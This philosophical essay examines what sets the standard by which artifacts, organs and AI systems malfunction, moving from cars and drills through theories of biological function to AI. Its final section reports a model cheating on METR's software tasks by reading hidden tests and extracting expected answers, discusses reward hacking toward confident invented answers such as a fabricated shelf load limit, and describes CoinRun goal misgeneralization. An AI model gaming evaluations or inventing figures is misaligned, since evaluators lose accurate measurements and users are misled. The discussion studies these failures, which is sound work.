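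Suppose you come back to your car and find that you left the lights on. They are now very dim, so you expect that the battery is too weak to start the car. Vaesen says you can still judge that the car ought to start, and that this judgment can't be the same thing as your expectation because it contradicts it.

His conclusion seems right, but the example has a weakness like that of the empty pen. Franssen treats a torch with an empty battery as a torch in the wrong circumstances, not as one that has failed. By the same reasoning, one might say that a car with a flat battery ought *not* to start, because nothing in its design would let it. A better example is a car with a charged battery and a starter motor that you have just noticed is broken. You are then sure that the car won't start, but something is clearly wrong with it, so the standard isn't a prediction.

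The third case is a car that won't start because it is old. The car is malfunctioning and is a poor means of transportation. But no designer has ever made a car that doesn't wear out, so it would be implausible to say that the manufacturer ought to have done better. The judgment about the car therefore doesn't translate into a judgment about the manufacturer's conduct.

The old car example works against a realist who considers only designers' reasons, but a realist can also consider other people's. The car's condition gives its owner a reason to have it serviced or scrapped, and gives anyone relying on it to catch a train a reason to call a taxi. Dancy requires only that the claim about the car favor some action, and it favors these. So the example shows that an artifact can fail through no fault of its maker, but it doesn't show that the failure would matter independently of anyone's reasons.

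Vaesen says that his arguments may not be decisive and that he wants to shift the burden of proof. He proposes that a standard for an artifact is conditional on its role. If a machine is to count as an adder, it ought to give 11 when someone enters 7 and 4. Read strictly, this would make failure impossible, because a machine that gave 12 would not count as an adder and the standard for adders wouldn't apply to it. Vaesen avoids this by assuming, after Daniel Dennett, that somebody designed the machine to add. Its design history then makes it an adder even when it gives the wrong sum, so his account relies on design after all.

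### Franssen's users

Franssen starts from Dancy's view that normativity concerns reasons, but he concludes that judgments about artifacts are normative. On his account, to call something a malfunctioning drill is to say that its features give a person a reason not to use it for drilling. To call it a good drill is to say that its features give a person who wants to drill a hole a reason to use it.

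He adds that the reason concerns only the use the thing was designed for, since a burnt-out iron can still work well as a paperweight. The circumstances must also be right, and the user must have the necessary abilities and know how to use the thing. A good car, for example, gives a twelve-year-old no reason to drive to school. These conditions also help with Anna's clock. She has a reason to consult it because she knows about the extra ten minutes, while her guest does not know how to use it.

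Franssen gives a separate account of the word "ought". He says that "the drill ought to work" is a category mistake if taken literally, because drills don't act for reasons. He takes the speaker to mean that she is justified in expecting the drill to work. She may be justified by evidence, such as the testing that went into the design, or she may have a right to the drill's performance because a manufacturer, retailer or repairer promised it.

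Franssen can use the idea of a promise to explain the broken starter motor. If a garage has just charged you for a new one, you have a right to a car that starts, even while you can see that it won't. A promise is harder to find for the old car. The manufacturer's promises ran out long ago, and the evidence suggests that the car won't start. Franssen would have to say that the car is malfunctioning but deny that it ought to start, which is a strange pair of claims. He could perhaps reply that people who say "it ought to start" about such a car only mean that it is malfunctioning.

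If someone asks why you have a reason not to use the drill, "because it's broken" seems to be a good answer. But on Franssen's analysis, to say that the drill is malfunctioning is already to say that you have such a reason, so the answer seems to explain the reason by restating it. He can reply that the drill's physical features explain the reason. But not every feature that gives someone a reason against using a thing is a malfunction. Floridi and his coauthors point out that a car's exhaust fumes are a reason not to drive it, although an ordinary car that pollutes isn't malfunctioning. Requiring a decisive reason doesn't help, because a car with a horrible squeal is malfunctioning even if it still makes sense to drive it.

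### Why software might be unable to malfunction

To deal with these cases, Floridi and his coauthors distinguish dysfunction from misfunction. An artifact dysfunctions if it performs its function less reliably or effectively than people can justifiably expect of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it will usually start the car but sometimes won't. An artifact misfunctions if it does its job but also has a bad side effect that comparable artifacts avoid. A camera that takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer misfunctions. Exhaust fumes don't count as a misfunction as long as cars can't practically avoid them, but they may if clean cars become a real alternative.

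*The Metaphysics of Malfunction* describes telephones as always subject to malfunction, simply because they are telephones. Floridi and his coauthors argue that the same is not true of every artifact with a function. They make an exception for software because dysfunction involves comparing one item with others of its type. One screwdriver can be more worn than another, but all copies of a program contain the same instructions, so no copy performs worse than the rest if the hardware is sound.

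Suppose a programmer is supposed to write a program that multiplies two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, but types *x* + *y* by mistake. A user who enters 3 and 4 gets 7 instead of 12. Floridi and his coauthors say the user's copy is not malfunctioning. It computes *x* + *y*, as its design requires, and so does every other copy. The error is in the design, and only the designer is responsible for it.

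They treat side effects in much the same way. In 2008, a patch for the online game *EVE Online* used a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start up, and several thousand computers then failed to start. Every copy of the patch had this flaw, so there was no normal copy for comparison. A whole type of software can misfunction only relative to a comparable type. If one word processor restarts whenever a user performs a certain sequence of steps, and another with the same functions doesn't, the first misfunctions in what they call a loose sense.

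The argument about the copies is sound, but it doesn't establish that software can't fail. The answer 7 is what the code requires, but it is wrong by the original specification and by the standard for multiplication programs. Floridi and his coauthors accept that the design departs from its specification, and deny only that the copy departs from its design. Someone who buys the program will care more about the specification, and telling her that it adds perfectly doesn't answer her complaint that it doesn't multiply.

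De Haas and Houkes challenge the argument more directly in *Can't Software Malfunction?* (2025). They say it assumes that software is a self-contained unit through which an engineer completely controls what a machine does. In practice, software has become too complex for any technique to locate every fault reliably, and making and running it involves many people and processes. A program's performance can therefore vary in undesirable ways without any hardware failure or design error. In a summary of the paper, De Haas adds that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it.

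### Trained models

A trained model is a harder case because nobody wrote its behavior. Its developers wrote the training code, and training set the parameters. Part of the argument about software still applies. Two copies with the same parameters assign the same probabilities to the possible replies to a question, apart from small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic. The software usually picks a reply at random according to those probabilities, so one copy may answer correctly while the other doesn't, even though they are equally reliable.

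The other part of the argument is that every remaining fault comes from the design, but it's unclear what the design would be. If it consists of the parameters, then the model trivially does what its design requires, whatever it outputs, and we couldn't use the design to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. If the design is the training code, the model may still give a false answer even when that code worked exactly as its programmers intended and lowered the loss at every stage. An engineer could point to the plus sign in the multiplication program and say who typed it, but she may find nothing comparable in the model.

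A defender could reply that choosing the training data and rewards is also a kind of design, so a false answer always shows that somebody chose badly. Sometimes it does. If the developers rewarded confident answers without checking whether they were true, they made a mistake that someone could have pointed out at the time. But to claim this is always so, the defender has to count any choice that led to a bad result as a design error, even if nobody could have known better. The developers would then be responsible for every false answer by definition, and de Haas and Houkes reject this assumption of complete control.

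An AI model can still be judged by its developers' written specification, its users' purposes or the standard for its kind, though choosing among these is a further problem. None of them requires anyone to have written the model's behavior. A model sold as a calculator that answers 12 to 7 + 4 is wrong by the standard for calculators, even if no engineer can find the mistake that produced the answer.

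Misfunction carries over more easily, since it depends on a comparison between types. Suppose a model summarizes reports well but sometimes adds a reference to a nonexistent book. If comparable models summarize equally well without inventing books, the invention is an avoidable side effect and the model misfunctions. If no comparable model could avoid it, the invention would be an unavoidable side effect, like a car's exhaust fumes, and the model would not be misfunctioning in this sense. The references would still be false, though, and a reader would be right to call the summary wrong.

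## What sets the standard for a heart or other organ

Nobody designed the heart, so a cardiologist who judges that a patient's heart is failing can't appeal to a designer's intentions or a buyer's purposes. Her judgment still seems at least as secure as a repairer's judgment of a clock. Something is wrong with a heart if it moves too little blood to supply the body. A heart that pumps well but beats too quietly for her to hear makes her work harder, but it may have nothing wrong with it.

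The standard for a heart is usually explained by its function, which is to pump blood, not to make a noise. This works only if we can say why pumping is the function and why a heart that can't pump still has that function. Otherwise, we can't distinguish a failing heart from a stone, which doesn't pump blood either.

### What earlier hearts did

In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there (quoted in Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009, *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*). Pumping blood fits this definition because it is a consequence of the heart's being there, and hearts are there because pumping keeps their owners alive.

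Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, replied with a counterexample. A scientist notices that a hose carrying chlorine has split, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The release of gas is a result of the split and also the reason the split is still there. Wright's definition therefore makes releasing gas the function of the split, which is absurd.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by requiring a history of natural selection. On their selected-effects account, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that caused selection to favor them. Ancestral animals whose hearts pumped blood better left more offspring, which inherited similar hearts, so hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood. Those hearts also made a thumping sound, but the sound didn't help animals survive, so making it isn't the heart's function. A failing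 heart malfunctions because it can't pump blood properly, which is what selection favored earlier hearts for doing.

Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, object that the selected-effects account presupposes the norms it is supposed to explain, because selection favors a new trait only if the trait is already useful, and "useful" is an evaluative word. I think a selected-effects theorist can reply that selection requires only that a trait cause its bearers to leave more offspring, which is an ordinary causal fact.

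Their complaint about severity is harder to answer. Total heart failure is nearly always fatal without massive medical help, while a slightly short-sighted monkey may get by if it listens more carefully for predators. The heart and the eye both fail to do what selection favored, and the theory alone gives no way to rank the failures. A theorist could add a measure of how strong past selection was, but that would describe the danger to the animal's ancestors rather than to the animal itself.

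### What the heart contributes now

Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to whichever capacity of a system we choose to explain. If we want to explain how the body circulates blood, the heart's function is to pump. On his account, a part's function has nothing to do with why the part exists.

On Cummins's account, the heart's function is to make sounds if we want to explain how a clinic diagnoses disease. *Norms of Nature*, a review in Metapsychology of a book by Paul Sheldon Davies, calls this the "promiscuity" of such accounts. Cummins's account also has a problem with failing hearts. It shows that a failing heart contributes less to circulation than it did, but not that it ought to contribute more. The same heart contributes a good deal to the body's capacity to die. A cardiologist can add that circulation is the capacity that matters, but the standard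 then comes from her claim and not from Cummins's analysis.

Boorse took the relevant capacities to be survival and reproduction, which he regarded as the goals of organisms. A part's function is its typical contribution to those goals among organisms of the same species, sex and age. A heart is dysfunctional if it contributes less than is typical. Most failing hearts clearly count as dysfunctional by this standard, because most hearts of any given age do better. The standard also depends on a comparison with other hearts, and a medical measurement lets us test whether that is right.

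### Ejection fraction

The heart's left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to most of the body, doesn't empty completely when it contracts. Its ejection fraction is the share of its blood that it pumps out:

ejection fraction = (volume when full − volume after the beat) / volume when full.

Here are three hearts, with invented but realistic volumes in milliliters:

| Heart | When full | After the beat | Pumped per beat | Ejection fraction |
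|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy untrained adult | 120 | 50 | 70 | 58% |
| Endurance athlete | 240 | 125 | 115 | 48% |
| Patient with a stiff ventricle | 80 | 32 | 48 | 60% |

The athlete has the lowest ejection fraction but pumps the most blood. The patient has the highest, but his ventricle fills so poorly that each beat pumps little blood.

Clinicians use cut-offs for ejection fraction. In August 2026, European Society of Cardiology guidelines (ESC, 2026) divided heart failure into two types, one with reduced ejection fraction (below 50 percent) and one with preserved ejection fraction (50 percent or more). Patients in both groups have heart failure, so a fraction of 50 percent or more doesn't show that a heart is healthy. The guidelines also removed a class for fractions of 41 to 49 percent. Marianna Adamo, who helped lead the work, said that the class had originally reflected the entry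 criteria of clinical trials, and that these patients probably respond to similar treatments to patients with lower fractions. Four months earlier, the Heart Failure Society of America (HFSA, 2026) had said that clinicians should recognize the same class as a distinct condition.

A patient whose ejection fraction was 45 percent all year moved from one class to another without any change in his heart. An international group of experts went further than the Europeans by moving away from rigid cut-offs. ScienceAlert quotes the group as calling the cut-offs in its earlier definition "arbitrary", and according to the World Heart Federation's *Global experts update heart failure definition to improve prevention, diagnosis and care*, the new definition allows for differences by sex, age and ethnicity. The committees disagreed about how to sort patients by a measurement, but they could all agree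 that a heart ought to supply the body with blood, so whether a heart is failing is not arbitrary.

Averages don't set the standard either. A ventricle's ejection fraction is the share of its blood that it pumps out with each beat. *Sport-related differences in QT dispersion and echocardiographic parameters in male athletes* cites a pooled average of 67 percent for sedentary people and a reference range that begins above 53 percent. In *Reduced Ejection Fraction in Elite Endurance Athletes*, Claessen, De Bosscher and colleagues (2023) scanned 281 athletes and found 30 with a left ventricular ejection fraction below 50 percent at rest. Another 14 had a low fraction only in the right ventricle, which pumps blood to the lungs. These 44 athletes were as fit as the others, measured by how much oxygen they could use. During exercise, their left ventricular ejection fraction rose by 18 percentage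 points on average, compared with 14 for the rest, although its peak was still lower.

This doesn't prove that all 44 hearts were healthy. Athletes with low fractions tended to have more of the genetic variants associated with dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease in which the heart enlarges and weakens. None developed symptoms of heart failure over an average of 4.4 years, but one athlete with a low right-sided fraction had a sudden cardiac death. To tell healthy hearts from diseased ones, doctors can measure how they respond to exercise. *Cardiopulmonary Exercise Testing in the Differential Diagnosis* describes a study of men in which the fraction rose by more than 11 points during exercise in 96 percent of athletes with enlarged ventricles and somewhat low fractions, but in only 23 percent of patients with dilated cardiomyopathy. The researchers worked at one specialist center and already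 knew the men's diagnoses, so the test may distinguish athletes from patients less well elsewhere.

Boorse could accept all of this, because he compares how much hearts contribute to survival and reproduction, not their ejection fractions, and an athlete's heart contributes as much as anyone's. But then an unusual measurement matters only as evidence about that contribution. His theory also has to handle cases where poor contributions become typical. If a virus weakened most people's hearts, a weak heart would be typical, but cardiologists would say that most hearts were failing. Boorse could average over many generations instead of one, which helps with a sudden epidemic but not with a defect that the species has always had.

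### Sperm

Millikan's example of sperm shows the problem with averages more clearly. A man releases tens of millions of sperm or more at a time, and usually none of them fertilizes an egg. If the standard for sperm were what they do on average, a sperm that died before reaching an egg would meet it. The selected-effects account easily explains why the function of a sperm is nevertheless to fertilize an egg. Each of a man's ancestors came from a sperm that did so, and he produces sperm today because those sperm succeeded.

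Nearly all sperm fail to fertilize an egg, but that alone doesn't make them defective. A sperm with two tails that can only swim in circles is defective, but a healthy sperm that reaches the egg second is not, because it could have fertilized the egg if another hadn't got there first. The late sperm is more like Franssen's torch with an empty battery. Neander's wording allows for this, since she counts a part as malfunctioning when it *cannot* do what selection favored.

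A defender of Boorse can try to use the same distinction, and say that a typical sperm is able to fertilize an egg but never gets the chance. That seems right, but Boorse's theory was about typical contributions, and a typical sperm contributes nothing. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes a newer version of the goal-based view, in which a function is a regular contribution that a *type* of trait makes to organisms' goals. Sperm as a type contribute regularly, even though almost every individual sperm fails.

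### Bodies that maintain themselves

Christensen and Bickhard start from the whole organism instead of its parts. A rock holds together without doing anything, and if it splits, it becomes two smaller rocks. A living cell has to keep taking in energy and using it to repair itself, or it breaks down. Whatever contributes to this activity is useful to the cell, and for Christensen and Bickhard, serving a function means contributing in this way.

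Mossio and colleagues define a trait as having a function if it meets three conditions: it helps to maintain the organism, the organism produces and maintains it, and the organism has different parts that contribute in different ways. The heart meets all three. It circulates blood, the body keeps the heart's tissue alive, and the lungs and kidneys contribute in other ways. Oxygen is useful but has no function, because the body doesn't make it and so it fails the second condition. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, but it fails the third condition because it has no distinct parts with different roles.

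This account can explain why some failures are worse than others. People can't live without circulation, so the heart's pumping is indispensable. Someone who goes blind can survive, but has to find other ways of getting food and moving about.

Mossio and colleagues' account has more trouble explaining malfunction. They say that a dysfunctional trait meets the second and third conditions but not the first. But by their definition, a trait that doesn't meet the first condition has no function to fail to perform. They reply that we identify functions for a class of organisms with a certain organization, so a stopped human heart still falls under the standard for human hearts. The account then relies partly on what other hearts do, or on what this one used to do, not just on the body's present state.

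A weak heart that still keeps its owner alive raises a different problem, because it does contribute to survival. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, argues that if survival is the only norm, everything works properly until the organism dies. Saborido, Moreno and Mossio tried to solve this by adding regulation to their account. On their revised view, an organ malfunctions if the body signals it to change what it is doing and it can't respond. When a frightened man starts to run, for example, his coronary artery ought to widen, and it malfunctions if it doesn't. But Barandiaran points out that on this view an artery can't malfunction while its owner is resting, even if it has narrowed enough to harm him eventually.

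He proposes a graded standard instead. When an organism is in danger, some process must change by at least a certain amount for the organism to survive. A trait works properly if its effects go in the required direction and fast enough. By this standard, a heart that pumps too slowly would be "subfunctional", a stopped heart would be "nonfunctional", and a heart that slowed down when the body needed more blood would be "malfunctional" in his narrower sense. This fits medical judgment better, since cardiologists treat many patients whose hearts work poorly but are not yet killing them.

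Sperm are a problem for all these versions, because they do nothing to keep the man who produces them alive. Mossio and colleagues accept that sperm have no function in the individual. They suggest that a lineage of organisms may itself be a larger self-maintaining system in which reproductive organs have functions, but they say this theory has yet to be worked out.

### Standards from a form of life

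Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), and Michael Thompson, whose work she drew on, start from sentences such as "The human heart pumps blood." On their view, this sentence is part of a description of how human beings live, not a claim about all or most hearts. Thompson's example is that the mayfly breeds shortly before dying, which is true of the mayfly even though most mayflies die before they can breed. The view therefore also covers sperm, most of which never fertilize an egg, without appealing to history.

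Only some true descriptions of a species set a standard. Foot supposes that the blue patch on a blue tit's head does nothing for the bird. If so, a blue tit without one would be unusual but not defective. An oak with shallow roots is defective, because oaks need deep roots to stay upright. Likewise, a failing heart is defective because human beings need circulating blood to live.

This view is weaker as a guide to settling disputes. If two biologists disagree about whether some feature matters in an animal's life, they will probably look at what the feature contributes to survival or how it evolved. Foot and Thompson could reply that such research helps us describe the form of life, but that this description is still different from a hypothesis about the past.

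### Davies's objection to selected effects

Davies (2000), in *Malfunctions*, argues that the selected-effects account only appears to have an advantage over its rivals in letting a part have a function it can't perform. Selection needs variation. Peppered moths' wings, for example, vary in color, and birds eat more of the moths whose wings stand out. Selection explains why wings of the better-hidden color spread, but it doesn't favor wings in general, since it works against some of them.

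The functional type therefore has to be the successful variant, and a wing belongs to it by having the color that selection favored. Likewise, if selection favored hearts with the structure needed for pumping, a heart belongs to the functional type only if it has that structure. A defective heart lacks it, so it isn't a member of the type, and the standard for members doesn't apply to it. Widening the type to include every variant would give the conspicuous wings the function of hiding the moth, although selection worked against them. Vaesen's adding machine raised a similar problem, since a strict definition excluded faulty adders.

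One reply is that the argument proves less than Davies claims. Most failing hearts once worked. Even if a heart has to start out with the right structure to belong to the type, Davies would need a separate argument to show that it stops belonging to the type when a disease damages it.

This reply doesn't help with hearts that were defective from birth. People with Holt-Oram syndrome, for example, have a mutation in a gene called TBX5 and often have a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. To include these hearts, a selected-effects theorist can define the type by how organs develop. An organ is a heart if it comes from roughly the same developmental process that produced the ancestral hearts and has a structure within some range of theirs. Selection then explains what hearts are for. A heart with a hole in it falls within the range, since only one gene went wrong and the organ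 still pumps. A shapeless lump of tissue in the chest doesn't count as a heart under this definition, so it can't be a defective one.

I think this answers the objection as it stands. An organ belongs to a type because of its ancestry and structure, whether or not it works, so a member of the type can fail. The range has vague edges, but so does the distinction between a badly deformed heart and a lump of tissue. Nanay worries about a related circularity, since biologists often decide what counts as a heart by asking what it is for. Sorting organs by development is meant to avoid that too, which requires describing the development without mentioning pumping. Nanay prefers to define functions modally, by what a trait would contribute if things were slightly different.

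Davies's deeper doubt is whether this heart is *supposed* to pump just because earlier hearts did. Sorting hearts into types can't remove that doubt, and he is willing to give up the idea of malfunction in nature altogether.

### A heart with no history

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the molecules form an exact copy of a healthy woman. The philosopher Donald Davidson invented a similar creature to ask about thought, but the case also raises a question about organs. The copy's heart has no ancestors, and nobody selected or designed it. After a year, its muscle weakens until she can't climb stairs. Is her heart failing?

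| Account of function | While the heart beats well | When it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | It has no function | It doesn't malfunction |
| Contribution to a capacity | Its function is to pump, if we are explaining circulation | It contributes less, but no standard says it ought to do more |
| Statistical normality | It contributes to survival | It is dysfunctional only if we compare her with human beings |
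| Self-maintenance | Its function is to pump | It malfunctions |
| Form of life | It is a good heart if she has the human form of life | It is defective on the same condition |

Millikan accepts the first result. Christensen and Bickhard think it shows that selected-effects functions make no causal difference, because two molecularly identical hearts could differ in whether they have a function. But many useful classifications depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, and the difference matters to the bank. A selected-effects theorist can say that "function" also classifies things by their history, and that the heart's function explains why there are hearts, which the copy's heart can't help to explain.

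A cardiologist would find this hard to accept. If she found fluid in the copy's lungs and a ventricle that barely moved, she would prescribe the same drugs as for anyone else, and she wouldn't withdraw the diagnosis after learning about the lightning. The theorist could reply that she is treating the copy's breathlessness, not a malfunction. That seems strained, because the cardiologist also believes that the copy's heart has gone wrong.

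The case only partly supports self-maintenance. Suppose the copy forms with a heart that never beats. The heart hasn't contributed anything, and the body hasn't had time to maintain it. Mossio and colleagues would have to class the copy as a human organism to say that her heart is dysfunctional. Barandiaran has an easier answer, because he defines a part's function by what the other parts need from it. Her brain and kidneys need circulating blood from the moment they form, so her heart already ought to be pumping it.

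I doubt that one bizarre example should decide between theories of ordinary hearts. But it does suggest that doctors judge a heart by what the living body needs, and that selection explains why most hearts meet that standard. What the body needs from a heart and what hearts were selected to do differ only in strange cases, which may be why the two are easy to confuse.

### Whether "ought" adds anything

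A critic might accept a theory of function and still object to the word "ought". If a heart's function is what selection favored in its ancestors, then "the heart ought to pump" means only that earlier hearts spread because they pumped. If its function is to maintain the body, it means only that the body will die unless the heart pumps. Either way, we could drop the "ought" without losing information.

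On a deflationary reading, the critic is nearly right. Philosophers of biology often call functions "normative" and mean only that a thing can fail to do what its function requires. The failure is real, because the standard doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, but the failure doesn't give anyone a reason to act. If a mosquito's mouthparts are too badly formed to pierce skin, they fail by the standard for mosquitoes, but nobody has any reason to repair them. A man may have excellent reasons to get a vasectomy, even though it stops his sperm from doing what they are for. People do have reasons to treat a failing human heart, but on this reading the reasons come from the patient's interests and wishes.

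The deflationary reading keeps more of the meaning of "ought" than the critic does. The fact that earlier hearts pumped doesn't imply that this heart is defective, unless we add that it belongs to the type and that the type has a function. When we say this heart ought to pump, we apply that classification to it without recommending anything.

Others think an organ's standard is a norm in the full sense. Saborido and Moreno write that "the very fact of life implies the presence of norms that instantiate objective values". Foot thought judgments about roots, hearts and human choices share the same pattern, so a person who breaks promises has a defect in her will much as an oak can have a defect in its roots. On this view, a heart's failure is bad whether or not anyone cares about it.

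David Hume argued that no "ought" follows from purely factual premises, which is an objection to explaining norms in physical terms. Bickhard (2004) argues that this relies on too narrow a view of definition. If every new term were an abbreviation for old ones, we could replace "ought" with purely factual words, and nothing normative would be left. But some definitions, such as the axioms of geometry, fix what terms like "point" and "line" mean without giving us phrases to replace them. Bickhard thinks norms could therefore emerge from physical processes.

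Even if he is right about definition, that doesn't show that the resulting norms matter. According to Mossio and colleagues, a self-maintaining system "must" behave in certain ways because it would otherwise cease to exist, and this makes its conditions of existence the norms of its activity. They don't think the parts of a candle flame have functions, but the flame as a whole maintains itself, and it too must keep drawing in air or go out. Few people would say that a flame does anything wrong by going out, or that going out is bad for it. The flame seems to need air only in the sense that it would go out without it, and it is hard to see why "must" would mean more than that for a bacterium.

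Christensen and Bickhard could point out that a bacterium, unlike a flame, has machinery for repairing itself and responding to damage. This difference is important, but it only makes the bacterium better at surviving and doesn't show that its survival is good. Someone who thinks that living things have a good of their own will find the full reading natural, but facts about repair alone don't establish that view. The deflationary reading needs fewer assumptions and is enough to explain how a heart can fail.

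### Standards before agents

Long before animals existed, some bacterium must have had a broken flagellum, the rotating tail that lets it swim. Nothing alive then could have criticized the flagellum or had the idea of a standard. If the flagellum was still defective, then standards for things existed before agents did.

On the deflationary reading, a flagellum that didn't work was defective even before there were investigators, and this is not mysterious. Most of the accounts differ only about when such standards began. On the selected-effects account, the first flagellum had no function, however well it worked, and flagella acquired one only when selection had favored them for swimming. On the self-maintenance account, a flagellum could have a function as soon as it helped a cell keep itself alive. Boorse's account requires only a population to compare the flagellum with. Cummins's account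 is an exception if an investigator's interests decide which capacity counts, because there were no investigators then.

If life carries objective values, as the full reading holds, then it was bad, and not merely true, that the flagellum broke, even though this happened billions of years before anyone could regret it. Foot's version is easier to believe than this may sound, because she held that a plant can be defective without anyone having a reason to help it. In her view, only creatures that can act on reasons have them.

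Philosophers who explain all norms by reasons, as Raz and Dancy do, can agree that the flagellum was broken and that the bacterium starved. But they will deny that the flagellum violated a norm unless its condition could give someone a reason to act. Sellars's remark that talk of rules would be empty without agents who recognize them suggests a similar view, although he wasn't discussing biological functions. The disagreement is about whether a standard that nobody could yet apply, and that gave nobody a reason, deserves to be called a norm, and not about the biology.

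## Which standard an AI system fails when it goes wrong

An AI system can be judged by what its developers intended, its written specification, its training history, or what the people who pay for it want. The same behavior can fail by one of these standards and succeed by another, even in ordinary use, whereas theories of what a heart is for disagree mostly about strange cases.

### An aquarium on a bookcase

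Suppose a customer asks the AI assistant on a furniture shop's website whether a certain bookcase will hold an aquarium. The shop's manuals give no weight limit, but the assistant replies that each shelf holds 80 kilograms, a figure with no basis. At least five standards might apply to this reply.

| Standard | How to find out what it requires | Verdict on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| What the developers intended | Ask them, and read their plans from before the incident | Fails, if they wanted true answers |
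| Their written specification | Read the version in force that day | Fails, if it calls for admitting uncertainty |
| The training objective | Run the scoring program on the reply | May do well, if raters liked definite answers |
| What training selected for | Study the training records and test the system in new conditions | Unclear |
| What the shop or the customer was promised | Read the contract, the advertising and the request | Fails, if the shop promised answers from its manuals |

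Developers' intentions are a natural place to start, because design does much to set the standard for clocks and drills. But hundreds of people may work on a language model without sharing any intention about aquariums. What developers say after an incident is also weaker evidence than what they wrote before it, because by then they have a reputation to protect.

A published specification is easier to check. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that, under the company's Model Spec, indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. But a specification can leave open how likely an answer must be to be right before a system should give it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer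 and no answer above a wrong one, without giving numbers. The ranking doesn't settle whether an assistant that answers whenever it has a 60 percent chance of being right is too bold or too timid.

The training objective gives numbers, though outsiders can rarely run the program that computes them. It may also favor the wrong replies. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that a reward model inherits this bias from them, and calls the result a form of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by sounding sure rather than by being right. If the assistant's training went this way, "80 kilograms" would have scored better than "I don't know".

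What training selected for depends on which of the system's tendencies earned high scores and so became stronger, rather than on any formula. If two things always occurred together in training, we can't tell from the scores alone which one the system learned to respond to, and we need an experiment that separates them.

Promises can conflict too. The developer may have promised the shop that 95 percent of answers would be correct, while the shop promised its customers that every answer would come from a manual. One invented figure breaks the shop's promise but is compatible with the developer's.

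### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had to choose a standard before it could report a result for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It was estimating the model's 50% time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

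The model cheated on some of the tasks. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

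METR then worked out the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The model did the same things in every row. An invented example shows how the way we count a few runs can change the estimate so much. Suppose the model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and passes by cheating four times. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds in 3 runs out of 10, so 20 hours is beyond its horizon. If we discard the cheating runs, it succeeds in 3 out of 6, and 20 hours is its horizon. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds in 7 out of 10, and its horizon must be longer than 20 hours.

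METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. Transformer notes that this puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as success gives 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, but it applies a different standard, on which a run succeeds if the automatic check accepts it. That figure is no use to someone who wants to know how much finished software the model can deliver, though it might interest someone worried about how well the model gets around checks.

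Discarding the runs amounts to declining to judge them rather than applying a third standard. It left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The remaining runs also may not be a fair sample if the model cheated most on the tasks it found hardest.

Even the standard count of 11.3 hours may understate the model's ability, because a run in which it cheated is a failure to do the task as set but doesn't show that it couldn't have done the task honestly. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend, and from other scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

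METR's definition also covers two kinds of fault. A model that looks at the hidden tests when the instructions forbid it breaks a stated rule, while a model that exploits a bug the instructions don't mention goes against only the evident purpose of the task. METR believes the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so its results may depend partly on how plainly the standard was written.

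### Agents that ran past the coin

In METR's tests, the cheating could satisfy the check while defeating its purpose. A system can also act competently and still fail by the score its developers used to train it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known demonstration, using a simple video game called CoinRun.

In the game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks to play by rewarding them, a method called reinforcement learning. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. A program generated the levels, so an agent couldn't simply memorize a route. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

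The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward the designers had in mind, from the behavioral objective, which is the one the agent appears to pursue. Here the intended objective was to reach the coin, and the behavioral objective was apparently to move right. In training, an agent could not achieve one without the other.

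The word "apparently" is needed because the behavior also fits other descriptions, such as heading for the wall. To test this, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The researchers also examined the critic, a part of the training system that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. So the critic had learned to value being at the wall in place of the coin, while a different substitute guided the agent's movements. How far a goal can be inferred from such behavior is a separate problem.

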